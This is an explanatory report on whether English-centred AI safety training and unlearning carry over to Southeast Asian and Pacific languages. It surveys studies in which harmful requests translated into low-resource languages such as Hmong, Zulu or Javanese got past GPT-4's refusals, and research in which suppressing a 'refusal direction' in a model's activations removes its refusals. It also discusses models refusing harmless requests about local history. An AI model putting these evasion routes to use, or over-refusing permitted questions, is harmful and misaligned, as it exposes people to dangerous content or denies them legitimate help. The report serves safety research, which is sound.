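# Whether AI safety training and unlearning carry over to the languages of Southeast Asia and the Asia-Pacific

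## The region's languages, safety training and unlearning

A large language model learns to write by predicting trillions of words of text, most of them English. Its developer then gives it safety training, which uses mostly English examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Some developers also attempt unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it no longer gives out certain knowledge, such as a private person's address or how to build a weapon.

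People use the finished model in many languages besides English. A model that learned to refuse a request in English might not refuse it in Khmer, and a fact unlearned in English might still appear in Javanese output. When something learned or unlearned in one language carries over to another, researchers call it cross-lingual transfer. It is hard to study in Southeast Asia and the Pacific because the region has well over a thousand languages, and most of them have hardly any digital text.

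### How many languages

Southeast Asia has 1,308 indigenous languages and 671 million people, according to *SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of datasets in those languages. That is 18% of the world's languages and under 9% of its population. More than half of the languages are in Indonesia, which has over 700 according to Ethnologue's *What countries have the most languages?*. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that Cambodia has 27.

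The number of languages in the wider region depends on where its border is drawn, and especially on whether it includes Papua New Guinea. McCarthy (2015), in *The countries with the most spoken languages*, gave 1,313 languages for the Pacific, using figures from Ethnologue, the best-known catalogue of living languages. Papua New Guinea accounts for 839 of them. Most of the other 474 are in Australia, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. Adding those 474 to Southeast Asia's 1,308 gives 1,782, so a figure of about 1,800 describes Southeast Asia and the Pacific without Papua New Guinea. Including Papua New Guinea raises the total to 2,621. The whole of Asia and the Pacific has roughly 3,600. These totals are only approximate, because they combine counts from different years and may count a language twice if it is spoken on both sides of a border.

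Papua New Guinea has 839 languages, nearly two-thirds as many as Southeast Asia, but its 9.1 million people equal little more than 1% of Southeast Asia's population. According to Ethnologue's *Papua New Guinea*, schools there teach in 23 of these languages, and 314 are endangered. Languages across the Pacific are typically small, with an average of about 1,000 speakers each, according to Ethnologue's *What continents have the most indigenous languages?*

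The count also depends on definitions. McCarthy's figures include only languages with at least one native speaker. According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), the current edition of the catalogue also includes languages that have no native speakers but that a community still identifies with. Ethnologue's *Malaysia* gives 111 languages for the country, or 131 if established languages from elsewhere, such as English, are included. Linguists also have no firm rule for distinguishing a language from a dialect.

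### Speakers and digital text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. The usual scale comes from Pratik Joshi and colleagues, who in 2020 sorted 2,485 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. They based the classes on the amount of unlabelled text, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles, and the amount of labelled data, which is text that people have marked up for a task, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Class 0 contained 2,191 of the languages.

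| Class | What exists | Examples in or near the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plenty of text, plenty of labelled data | English, Mandarin, Japanese |
| 4 | Plenty of text, less labelled data | Vietnamese, Korean |
| 3 | A fair amount of text, little labelled data | Indonesian, Thai, Cebuano |
| 2 | Less text, a few small labelled datasets | Lao |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Javanese, Khmer, Burmese, Fijian |
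| 0 | Next to nothing of either | Warlpiri, Enga |

Enga, a Papuan language of the Papua New Guinea highlands, has a couple of hundred thousand speakers, which is a lot by local standards. But it has no Wikipedia, and it belongs in class 0 on that measure.

Javanese is the clearest example of a widely spoken language with relatively little text. In 2011, some 68 million people in Indonesia used it as their everyday language at home, compared with 43 million for Indonesian. Yet Indonesian ranks two classes higher because it is the language of government, schools and most of the press. Sundanese, with 32 million speakers at home, ranks no higher than Javanese. The Carnegie Endowment describes an early test in which researchers had ChatGPT translate thirty sentences each way between English and Indonesian. It got 28 right into English and 19 right into Indonesian. For Sundanese, the scores were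 nine and zero. Models have improved a great deal since, but Indonesian's higher scores are consistent with the larger amount of text available in it.

The scale may overstate the resources of some languages. Cebuano, from the Philippines, is in class 3, probably because a bot wrote most of its several million Wikipedia articles. Lovenia and colleagues list it among the languages with fewer resources than their number of speakers would warrant.

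Their catalogue covers 980 of the 1,308 languages, but more than 700 of those have only one or two datasets, often a word list or some raw text. Only 23 languages have twenty or more. Data for sentiment analysis, a basic and long-established task, exists for 22 languages, and published safety tests cover only a handful. Southeast Asian languages make up only 2.36% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, and eleven languages account for all of that share.

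Some languages lack text in large part because of politics and money. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, point to weak economic incentives, little institutional support, and past or present political oppression. The paper comes from the AI company Cohere, whose Aya project recruited volunteers around the world to write training data in their own languages. The Burmese effort began well, with 35 volunteers, but contributions stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

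### How a model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in text from the web, books and computer code. It picks up grammar and facts this way, along with whatever dangerous material the text contains. Meta reported that nearly 90% of the pretraining data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, was English. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all Southeast Asian languages together made up less than 0.5%.

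A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on written examples of requests with good answers. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Peppin and colleagues report that datasets for this stage are almost entirely in English.

The next stage is preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. OpenAI estimated that more than 96% of the data behind InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach to this stage later models followed, was in English.

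There are two common ways to use the comparisons. The older one trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that σ(score of *a* − score of *b*) fits the probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b*. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

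Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(a|x) / q(a|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / q(b|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and q is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage, assigns to the same answer. The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to that copy. In this example, *a* is a refusal and *b* is a harmful answer. At the start p equals q, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.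 The loss keeps falling as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

The formula has no term for language. Training on an English refusal changes weights that the model also uses to read Khmer. Whether this change makes it refuse in Khmer depends on how much of its internal processing the two languages share, which has to be measured.

Many services add a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. Guard models need their own training data, and here too English came first. Meta trained its first Llama Guard, in 2023, mostly on English examples. AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a regional guard model, SEA-Guard, in early 2026. According to Thian, in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, its developers trained it to recognize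 toxicity, self-harm and other unsafe content as people in Southeast Asia would understand them.

### Regional models

AI Singapore is better known for SEA-LION, a family of language models whose first version appeared in December 2023. SeaLLM, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, came out within days. Both cover Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, as well as English and Chinese. Sailor, from the Singapore company Sea Limited's research lab and a local university, followed in April 2024. The Carnegie Endowment counted 35 models for the region between 2020 and 2024.

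Most of the teams fine-tuned a foreign model on local text, because pretraining is expensive and needs more text than most of these languages have. Exceptions include PhoGPT for Vietnamese, MaLLaM for Malay and the first SEA-LION, though even its data was 64% English and 13% Southeast Asian, with Chinese and code making up the rest. SEA-LION has since switched to foreign models too. Thian lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, which are American, Chinese and Swiss models.

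A regional model fine-tuned from a base model starts with whatever refusals the base model learned, mostly in English, and the local fine-tuning may strengthen or weaken them. A model can also become more fluent in Thai without being trained on any new examples of what to refuse in Thai.

The gain in fluency, at least, is real. Lovenia and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish natural writing from the stiff prose typical of translations, then ran it on answers from 18 models in nine of the region's languages. It judged about 58% of SEA-LION's answers natural, against 17% for GPT-4 and 14% for Llama 3. The classifier was right only 79% of the time and the models date from 2024 or before, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

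### Why Khmer and Burmese take more tokens

A model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts each sentence into pieces, called tokens, and gives each token a number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or part of a single character.

Most tokenizers build their list of tokens from a sample of text. They start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly join the most frequent adjacent pair until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while Khmer and Burmese sequences are too rare to be joined, so their words stay in fragments. Their scripts also need more bytes, since the standard encoding uses three for each Khmer or Burmese character and one for a Latin letter. Before any joining, the word "Khmer" is five bytes in English and fifteen in its own script.

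Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed many more tokens to encode the same content in non-Latin scripts. Since providers charge by the token and models produce text one token at a time, speakers of these languages pay more and wait longer. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), puts the cost at up to five times that of equivalent use in English and reports that AI systems respond less to safeguards in these languages. Tokenization may partly explain this too. A dangerous word that is one common token in English can be split in Burmese into several fragments that were rare in the model's training data. AI Singapore built a tokenizer fitted to the region's languages for the first SEA-LION model.

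### What unlearning is for

Safety training changes how a model responds to a request, but the knowledge behind the answer can remain in the model. Unlearning targets that knowledge by changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. The developer assembles a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it must still answer, then adjusts the weights to worsen performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining on cleaned data would achieve this more reliably, but pretraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so developers won't do it for every complaint.

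Privacy is one reason to want unlearning. European data protection law gives people a right, within limits, to demand that a company erase their personal data. A company can delete a row from a database, but what a model learned is spread over billions of weights, so there is no single record to delete.

Copyright is another reason to use unlearning. News publishers in the United States and Canada have sued OpenAI over the use of their articles. AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION from scratch partly to avoid such disputes by using only data free of copyright. A developer that learns of the problem only after training cannot do this, and unlearning is one of its few remaining options.

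Models can also contain knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Refusals offer some protection, but users find ways around them, and anyone who downloads an open model can train them away. Neither method would recover the knowledge if it had actually been removed.

Each of these purposes assumes that when a model forgets something in one language, it also forgets it in others. For example, suppose Indonesian news reports included the home address of someone in Surabaya. If the model forgets the address in English but still outputs it in Indonesian, the people most likely to look for it can still get it.

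### Three views

Researchers disagree about how well safety training in English carries over to other languages. Some think it leaves other languages exposed, especially those with the least text. Others think a model represents much of what it learns in a form shared across languages, so safety training in English carries over even to languages in which the model was trained on few or no examples. A third group thinks many harms depend on a place's own slurs, laws, religions and politics, so a model needs local rules for them even if everything it learned in English transfers perfectly.

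## The view that English safety training leaves other languages exposed

Researchers who hold this view think a model's safeguards are strongest in English and weaker in languages with less digital text. They argue that a model can pick up enough Javanese in pretraining to give a harmful answer without learning to refuse in Javanese. Javanese speakers may then come across dangerous material that the same system withholds from English speakers, and anyone with a translation tool can use the language to get past the safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, wrote that unequal treatment of languages used to hurt mainly speakers of the disadvantaged languages, but now "leads to safety risks that affect all LLM users".

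### The first tests

Yong and colleagues, from Brown University, tested the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection in English, and translated them into twelve languages with Google Translate. They then translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand into answers that engaged with the request, refusals, and unclear answers, which were nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

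In English, GPT-4 answered five of the 520 requests, or about 1%. In Thai it answered 54, or 10%, and refused 86%. In Hmong, a language of southern China and the highlands of Vietnam, Laos and Thailand, it refused only 24, or under 5%. It answered 150 of the Hmong requests, or 29%, and gave unclear responses to the other 346, often just naming the language or translating the request into English. So the unsafe-response rate stayed down at 29% mostly because GPT-4's Hmong was poor. A model with better Hmong and the same safeguards might have answered far more.

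The paper is best known for a higher figure, 79%, which is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). It measures how often an attacker who tried all four would succeed. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu.

Shortly afterwards, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, the lab behind SeaLLM, published a test that used human rather than machine translation. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 315 harmful English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's published collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample. The resulting dataset, MultiJail,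 has 3,150 prompts and covers 18 kinds of harm.

The team ran MultiJail on ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of June 2023), GPT-4 and several open models. They translated the answers into English and used GPT-4 as an automatic judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers. These are some of the unsafe-response rates:

| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | SeaLLM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
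| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Korean | 9.8% | 3.8% | 12.7% |
| Thai | 18.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% | 26.0% |

Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. They sorted languages by their share of the Common Crawl web archive, so Vietnamese counted as high-resource, Thai as medium and Javanese as low. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful content was 4.3% for high-resource languages, 11.3% for medium and 14.9% for low.

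This trend depends heavily on Bengali, one of only three languages in the low group, along with Swahili and Javanese. Without Bengali, the group's average for ChatGPT drops to 8.3%, below that of the medium group. ChatGPT was also twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Thai as in Javanese, which has far less text. The test does clearly show that both OpenAI models were less safe in all nine languages than in English.

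A second test added a well-known jailbreak prompt to every request. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages, while GPT-4's rose to 28% in English and 41% in the others. The choice of language made proportionally less difference with the jailbreak prompt than without it.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures describe the safeguards of 2023. Researchers ran MultiJail again in 2026, and those results better reflect how current models behave.

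### How the gap could arise

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to understand and write many languages in pretraining, but later safety training teaches it to refuse in far fewer. After pretraining, the model can use facts from English text to answer in Thai. Deng and colleagues wrote that this multilingual ability is "not appropriately regulated in the later safety fine-tuning stage". Yong and colleagues used the term "mismatched generalization", which Alexander Wei and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023 for safety training that does not carry over to an area where the model is capable. Yong and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown how the safeguards fail but not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

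If this account is right, a language with almost no training text is relatively safe, because the model can't write a useful answer in it. The risk grows as the model becomes fluent, unless its refusals improve too. There is some evidence for this. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested Cohere's 101-language model before training it to refuse harmful requests. Human raters judged 89–90% of its answers to such requests to be harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi, so the model was no safer in English than in the other two until it had safety training. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated a smaller share harmful in languages the model wrote less well, such as Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%).

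In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to find the stage of training at which the gap appears. They first tested GPT-4 on machine translations of harmful requests from the same source as AdvBench. According to their summary, 35% of its responses in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in high-resource languages. English was not among the nine high-resource languages tested, although later papers often give the 1% as the rate for English. But Yong and colleagues had found about the same rate in English.

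The 35% figure is less reliable. The results for individual languages, including 34% for Javanese and 32% for Māori, average 30%. Shen and colleagues also excluded irrelevant answers, which made up 21% of GPT-4's answers in Javanese. When those are counted, about 27% of all the Javanese requests received harmful answers. Deng and colleagues, who used different requests and human translators, had found 11% for the same language and model. Both figures are far above the rate for English, but the first is more than twice the second.

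The more informative experiment used Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Shen and colleagues translated a set of English safety data into other languages and trained the model on all of them together. They then compared five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, with five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. None of the ten is a Southeast Asian language. These are the average harmful-answer rates:

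| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| With supervised fine-tuning on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| With reinforcement learning on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own safety-trained chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The pretrained model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, but every kind of safety training helped the high-resource languages more. Since the translated data covered the languages evenly, a shortage of safety examples could not fully explain the difference. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was "rooted in the pretraining stage", because the pretraining data contained too little Hausa or Igbo for the model to benefit from safety training in them.

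They tested this explanation directly and found little support for it. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text. The harmful-answer rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. ALMA's extra text in low-resource languages came from a small collection of translated sentences, so a much larger amount might have had a larger effect.

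### Why a reward model at chance cannot teach refusal

Shen and colleagues also looked at why reinforcement learning did so little. Their reward model, whose scores steer this kind of training, gave the better of two answers the higher score 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, where guessing would give 50%.

Suppose the reward model scores 100 pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. If it correctly scores the refusal higher in 63 pairs, training favours the harmful answer in the other 37, but on balance the model still learns to refuse. If it is right in only 49 pairs, the adjustments roughly cancel out, assuming the differences in score are of similar size. More training doesn't help, because the scores carry no information about which answer is safer. The model may instead learn other things the reward model favours, such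 as longer answers.

This fits the small improvement in the low-resource languages, from 80.4% to 78.0%, but it does not prove that pretraining was the cause. The reward model learned from machine-translated comparisons, and a poor translation can obscure the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Shen and colleagues list translation noise as a limitation. Their reward model was also weak in high-resource languages, at only 13 points above chance. The problem is specific to methods that use a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning, which does not use one, cut the low-resource rate to 70.6%.

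### The "dual curse"

The most forceful recent statement of this view is *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that models are "simultaneously more dangerous and less useful" in low-resource languages. In their account, the models are more dangerous because they answer harmful requests they would refuse in English, and less useful because they follow instructions less well and refuse harmless requests, especially about local religion, identity or history.

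The argument is partly political. Lucas and colleagues cite a Freedom House report that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and they warn that systems which miss real harm but block legitimate speech would suit governments that want to censor minorities. They also don't expect larger models to solve the problem. They argue that scaling helps most where data is already plentiful, and that developers who test safety mainly in English will notice progress mainly in English. Peppin and colleagues describe a related "vicious cycle" in which developers increasingly use models to write training data and grade other models, but models do both least reliably in the languages that most need better data.

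The paper opens by claiming that GPT-5 will produce ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese but refuses in English. It also claims that GPT-5 declines to help a Javanese-speaking student who asks about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, but gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer. The only source it cites for either claim is a paper by Shen and colleagues, published in January 2024, more than a year and a half before GPT-5 came out. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 with translations of stock harmful requests. Their paper reports no question about the killings, and they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. In a later version of the example, Lucas and colleagues name GPT-4. The claims may be true, but the cited paper does not support them for either model.

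The evidence for the second half of the curse has a similar weakness. Lucas and colleagues cite a 20-point drop in instruction-following, again from Shen and colleagues, and connect it with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. But the drop reflects GPT-4 giving more nonsensical or irrelevant answers to harmful requests, which shows that it was less competent in these languages but isn't evidence of over-refusal.

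Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures come largely from this one source and need independent replication. They also reviewed 207 studies and classed 189, or 91%, as English-only or dominated by English. The other 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The percentage is hard to interpret because their database searches required terms such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" and so did not sample safety research as a whole.

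### Whether training after pretraining comes too late

Lucas and colleagues go further than earlier authors by calling safety training after pretraining "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages, because reward models fail there. They want developers to build safety into pretraining instead. Their main evidence that this would work is a 78–89% reduction in harm, which they credit to a method called safety context distillation.

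That result came from Üstün and colleagues, who applied the method during fine-tuning, after pretraining. They gave an early version of Aya a written safety instruction and had it write refusals to harmful prompts in many languages. They then trained the final model on these refusals with the instruction removed, so that it would learn to refuse without it. The refusals made up 3% of the fine-tuning data. Human raters found that the share of harmful answers fell from 89–90% to between 4% and 11% in English, Arabic and Hindi. GPT-4, grading answers in eleven languages including Thai and Zulu, rated an average of 5% as harmful. The test requests came from the same collections as some of the training requests, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Even so, the best example in Lucas and colleagues' case for acting during pretraining shows that safety training can work afterward.

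The results for SeaLLM-v2 support the same conclusion. It had the lowest unsafe-response rates of the three models in the MultiJail table for Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, which Deng and colleagues attributed to safety tuning in those languages. Its rate was 26% in Bengali, which was outside its regional focus. Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, most of them harmless requests with ordinary answers. Its average unsafe-response rate in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. In another trial, raising the share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on general tests.

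In their own experiment, Lucas and colleagues tested guard models on 50 dialects of English. The best model without extra training was right 82.8% of the time on standard American English, 67.1% on average across the dialects, and 66.8% on Fiji English. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost closed the overall gap, though the models still missed more harmful text in six dialects. Lucas and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that later training can't fully make up for pretraining. It is at least as notable that later training removed nearly all of the gap.

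These results better fit a weaker version of the claim, that a model probably needs pretraining on a fair amount of text in a language before it can learn to refuse in it. Aya started from a model pretrained on about 100 languages, and SeaLLM had extra pretraining on text from the region. Neither result is much evidence about a language such as Enga, which has almost no text available for training.

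### What the literature reviews found

Researchers study safety mostly in English, and reviews of the research support this part of the view more firmly than the experiments do. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. English-only safety papers increased from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers covering any other language increased from 1 to 35. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, although the share covering other languages rose from 14% to 23%.

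About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. Papers on other languages always did, but they tended to cover many at once, which left little room to examine any one of them. The review also found that, of 24 top-ranked models with a published report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and attempts to find failures.

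*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 50 studies selected from roughly 1,500 records, deals more directly with transfer. It concludes that safety training in English "does not transfer reliably to other languages", and names limited coverage of those languages in pretraining data as the main reason. The review relies on the same papers by Yong, Deng, Shen and their colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the earlier experiments. It also cites newer work that found a shared internal structure behind refusals in different languages, which would be surprising if models learned to refuse separately in each one.

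## The view that safety carries over through representations languages share

Researchers who hold this view think a multilingual model converts text from any language into much the same internal form, works on that form, and then converts the result into the language of the answer. If so, training on English refusals changes a part of the model that also handles Thai and Indonesian, and developers might not need thousands of new examples for each language.

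### The shared middle space

A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer adjusts. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point, so they can measure how close the activations for two sentences are.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models place text with similar meanings close together, whatever its language. Its main evidence is that translations of the same sentence produce similar activations in the intermediate layers. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a three-stage process that several teams have proposed, in which the model maps the input language into a shared space of concepts, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language.

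Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found the pattern in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer Indian model, using English and five Indian languages. They trained a simple classifier to identify a text's language from the model's activations. It was right 99.6% of the time near the first layer, 40% at layer 11 and 96% near the last. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the middle layers still held some information about the language, but much less than the layers at either end.

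*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares how sentences are arranged relative to one another in different languages. It identifies each English sentence's five nearest neighbours, then checks whether the sentence's translation has the same neighbours in another language. In Llama 3 and Cohere's Aya Expanse, the overlap was greatest in the middle layers.

The representations that languages share might simply be English ones, since English dominates most training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The model's middle layers were still the most multilingual. But each language made up a quarter of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for a language with almost no training data.

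### English training and toxicity in 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) provides the best evidence that English safety training can carry over to other languages. It covers toxic language rather than refusals, and its results were much more encouraging than those of the 2023 test of GPT-4 in Zulu and Hmong, which Yong and Bach also worked on.

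The team trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English examples, each pairing a toxic continuation of a text with a harmless one. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages, including Indonesian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and Google's Perspective API automatically scored each continuation for toxicity. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the 17 languages.

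| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion weights) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team used a method on them that trained under 2% as many weights as full training. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic with this method than with full training.

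Li and colleagues then looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using English data, they identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons as sources of toxic text. Several of these neurons made related words more likely in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian and Malay. Turning down the 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had reduced the activity of the same neurons in every language, as expected if the languages share them.

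mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. To find out why, the team measured how well they could match sentences to their English translations using only the model's activations. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models. English training therefore helped most in languages the model already represented similarly to English. The effect would probably be smaller in Khmer or Javanese, but the team tested no low-resource languages because the toxicity scorer did not support them.

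Lower toxicity also does not mean that a model will refuse harmful requests, since it can politely explain how to make a weapon. Li and colleagues themselves noted that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusal.

### The refusal direction

To study refusals directly, researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

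r = (average of h(x) over harmful prompts) − (average of h(x) over harmless prompts)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt *x*, taken at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt. If a model had only two activations per token, with averages of (6, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, then r would be (5, 0), because only the first average differs between the two groups. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the direction r.

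In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that, in English, strengthening the direction made models refuse harmless requests and suppressing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated this in 14 languages, including Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They used Google Translate to produce the prompts for their dataset, PolyRefuse. Before any intervention, three open models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of harmful requests in English, 4.5% to 21.0% in Thai, and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language.

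The team then suppressed a direction calculated from one language and tested the model in all the others. Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai all worked. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to nearly 90% or more in nearly every language. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages. The Thai direction worked in English too, so these models do not seem to have a separate mechanism for refusing in each language.

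Strengthening the English direction in Google's Gemma 2 cut compliance to zero in most other languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues use "safety-aligned languages" to mean those in which a model already refuses reliably. Their result shows that such languages share a mechanism, but not that English training will make a model refuse in a language where it currently does not.

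### Why a shared direction is not enough

A model can refuse more often in some languages than in others even when they share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to separation, or how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's activations. The direction runs from the average of one group to the average of the other, so researchers can calculate it even when the groups overlap heavily.

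Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5 along the direction. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so it makes few mistakes. In another language, the same direction still triggers refusal, but harmful prompts average 4.5 and harmless ones 3.5, with a wide spread around each, so the scores separate the two groups poorly. Most harmful prompts fall below 5. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch more of them, but the model would also refuse many harmless requests. Strengthening the direction on every prompt has the same drawback, because it raises both groups' scores by the same amount.

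The team measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares the average distance *a* to prompts in the same group with the average distance *b* to prompts in the other:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, while a score near 0 means they overlap. The three models scored 0.31 to 0.50 in English and 0.21 to 0.28 in Thai, which fits the explanation. But separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 in Yoruba and only 0.22 in German, although it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

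### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages from Eastern Europe and Central Asia and tested them on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B. In this table, "class" is a language's position on the 0-to-5 scale of language resources.

| Language | Class | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
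|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Belarusian is in the same class as Indonesian and Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in the same class as Javanese, Khmer and Burmese. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, about half the original rates in those two languages. Some of the drop may come from a general increase in refusals, since the intervention applies to every prompt, harmful or not.

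Directions calculated from the two least-resourced languages were also less useful. Suppressing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, but suppressing the Bashkir one left it almost unchanged at 6%. Ivanova concluded that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how reliably the model already refuses in the language used to calculate the direction.

The compliance figures probably overstate how much usable harmful content the model produced, because they count every response except refusals, including nonsense. The study also relied on machine translation, which Ivanova checked using Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three languages.

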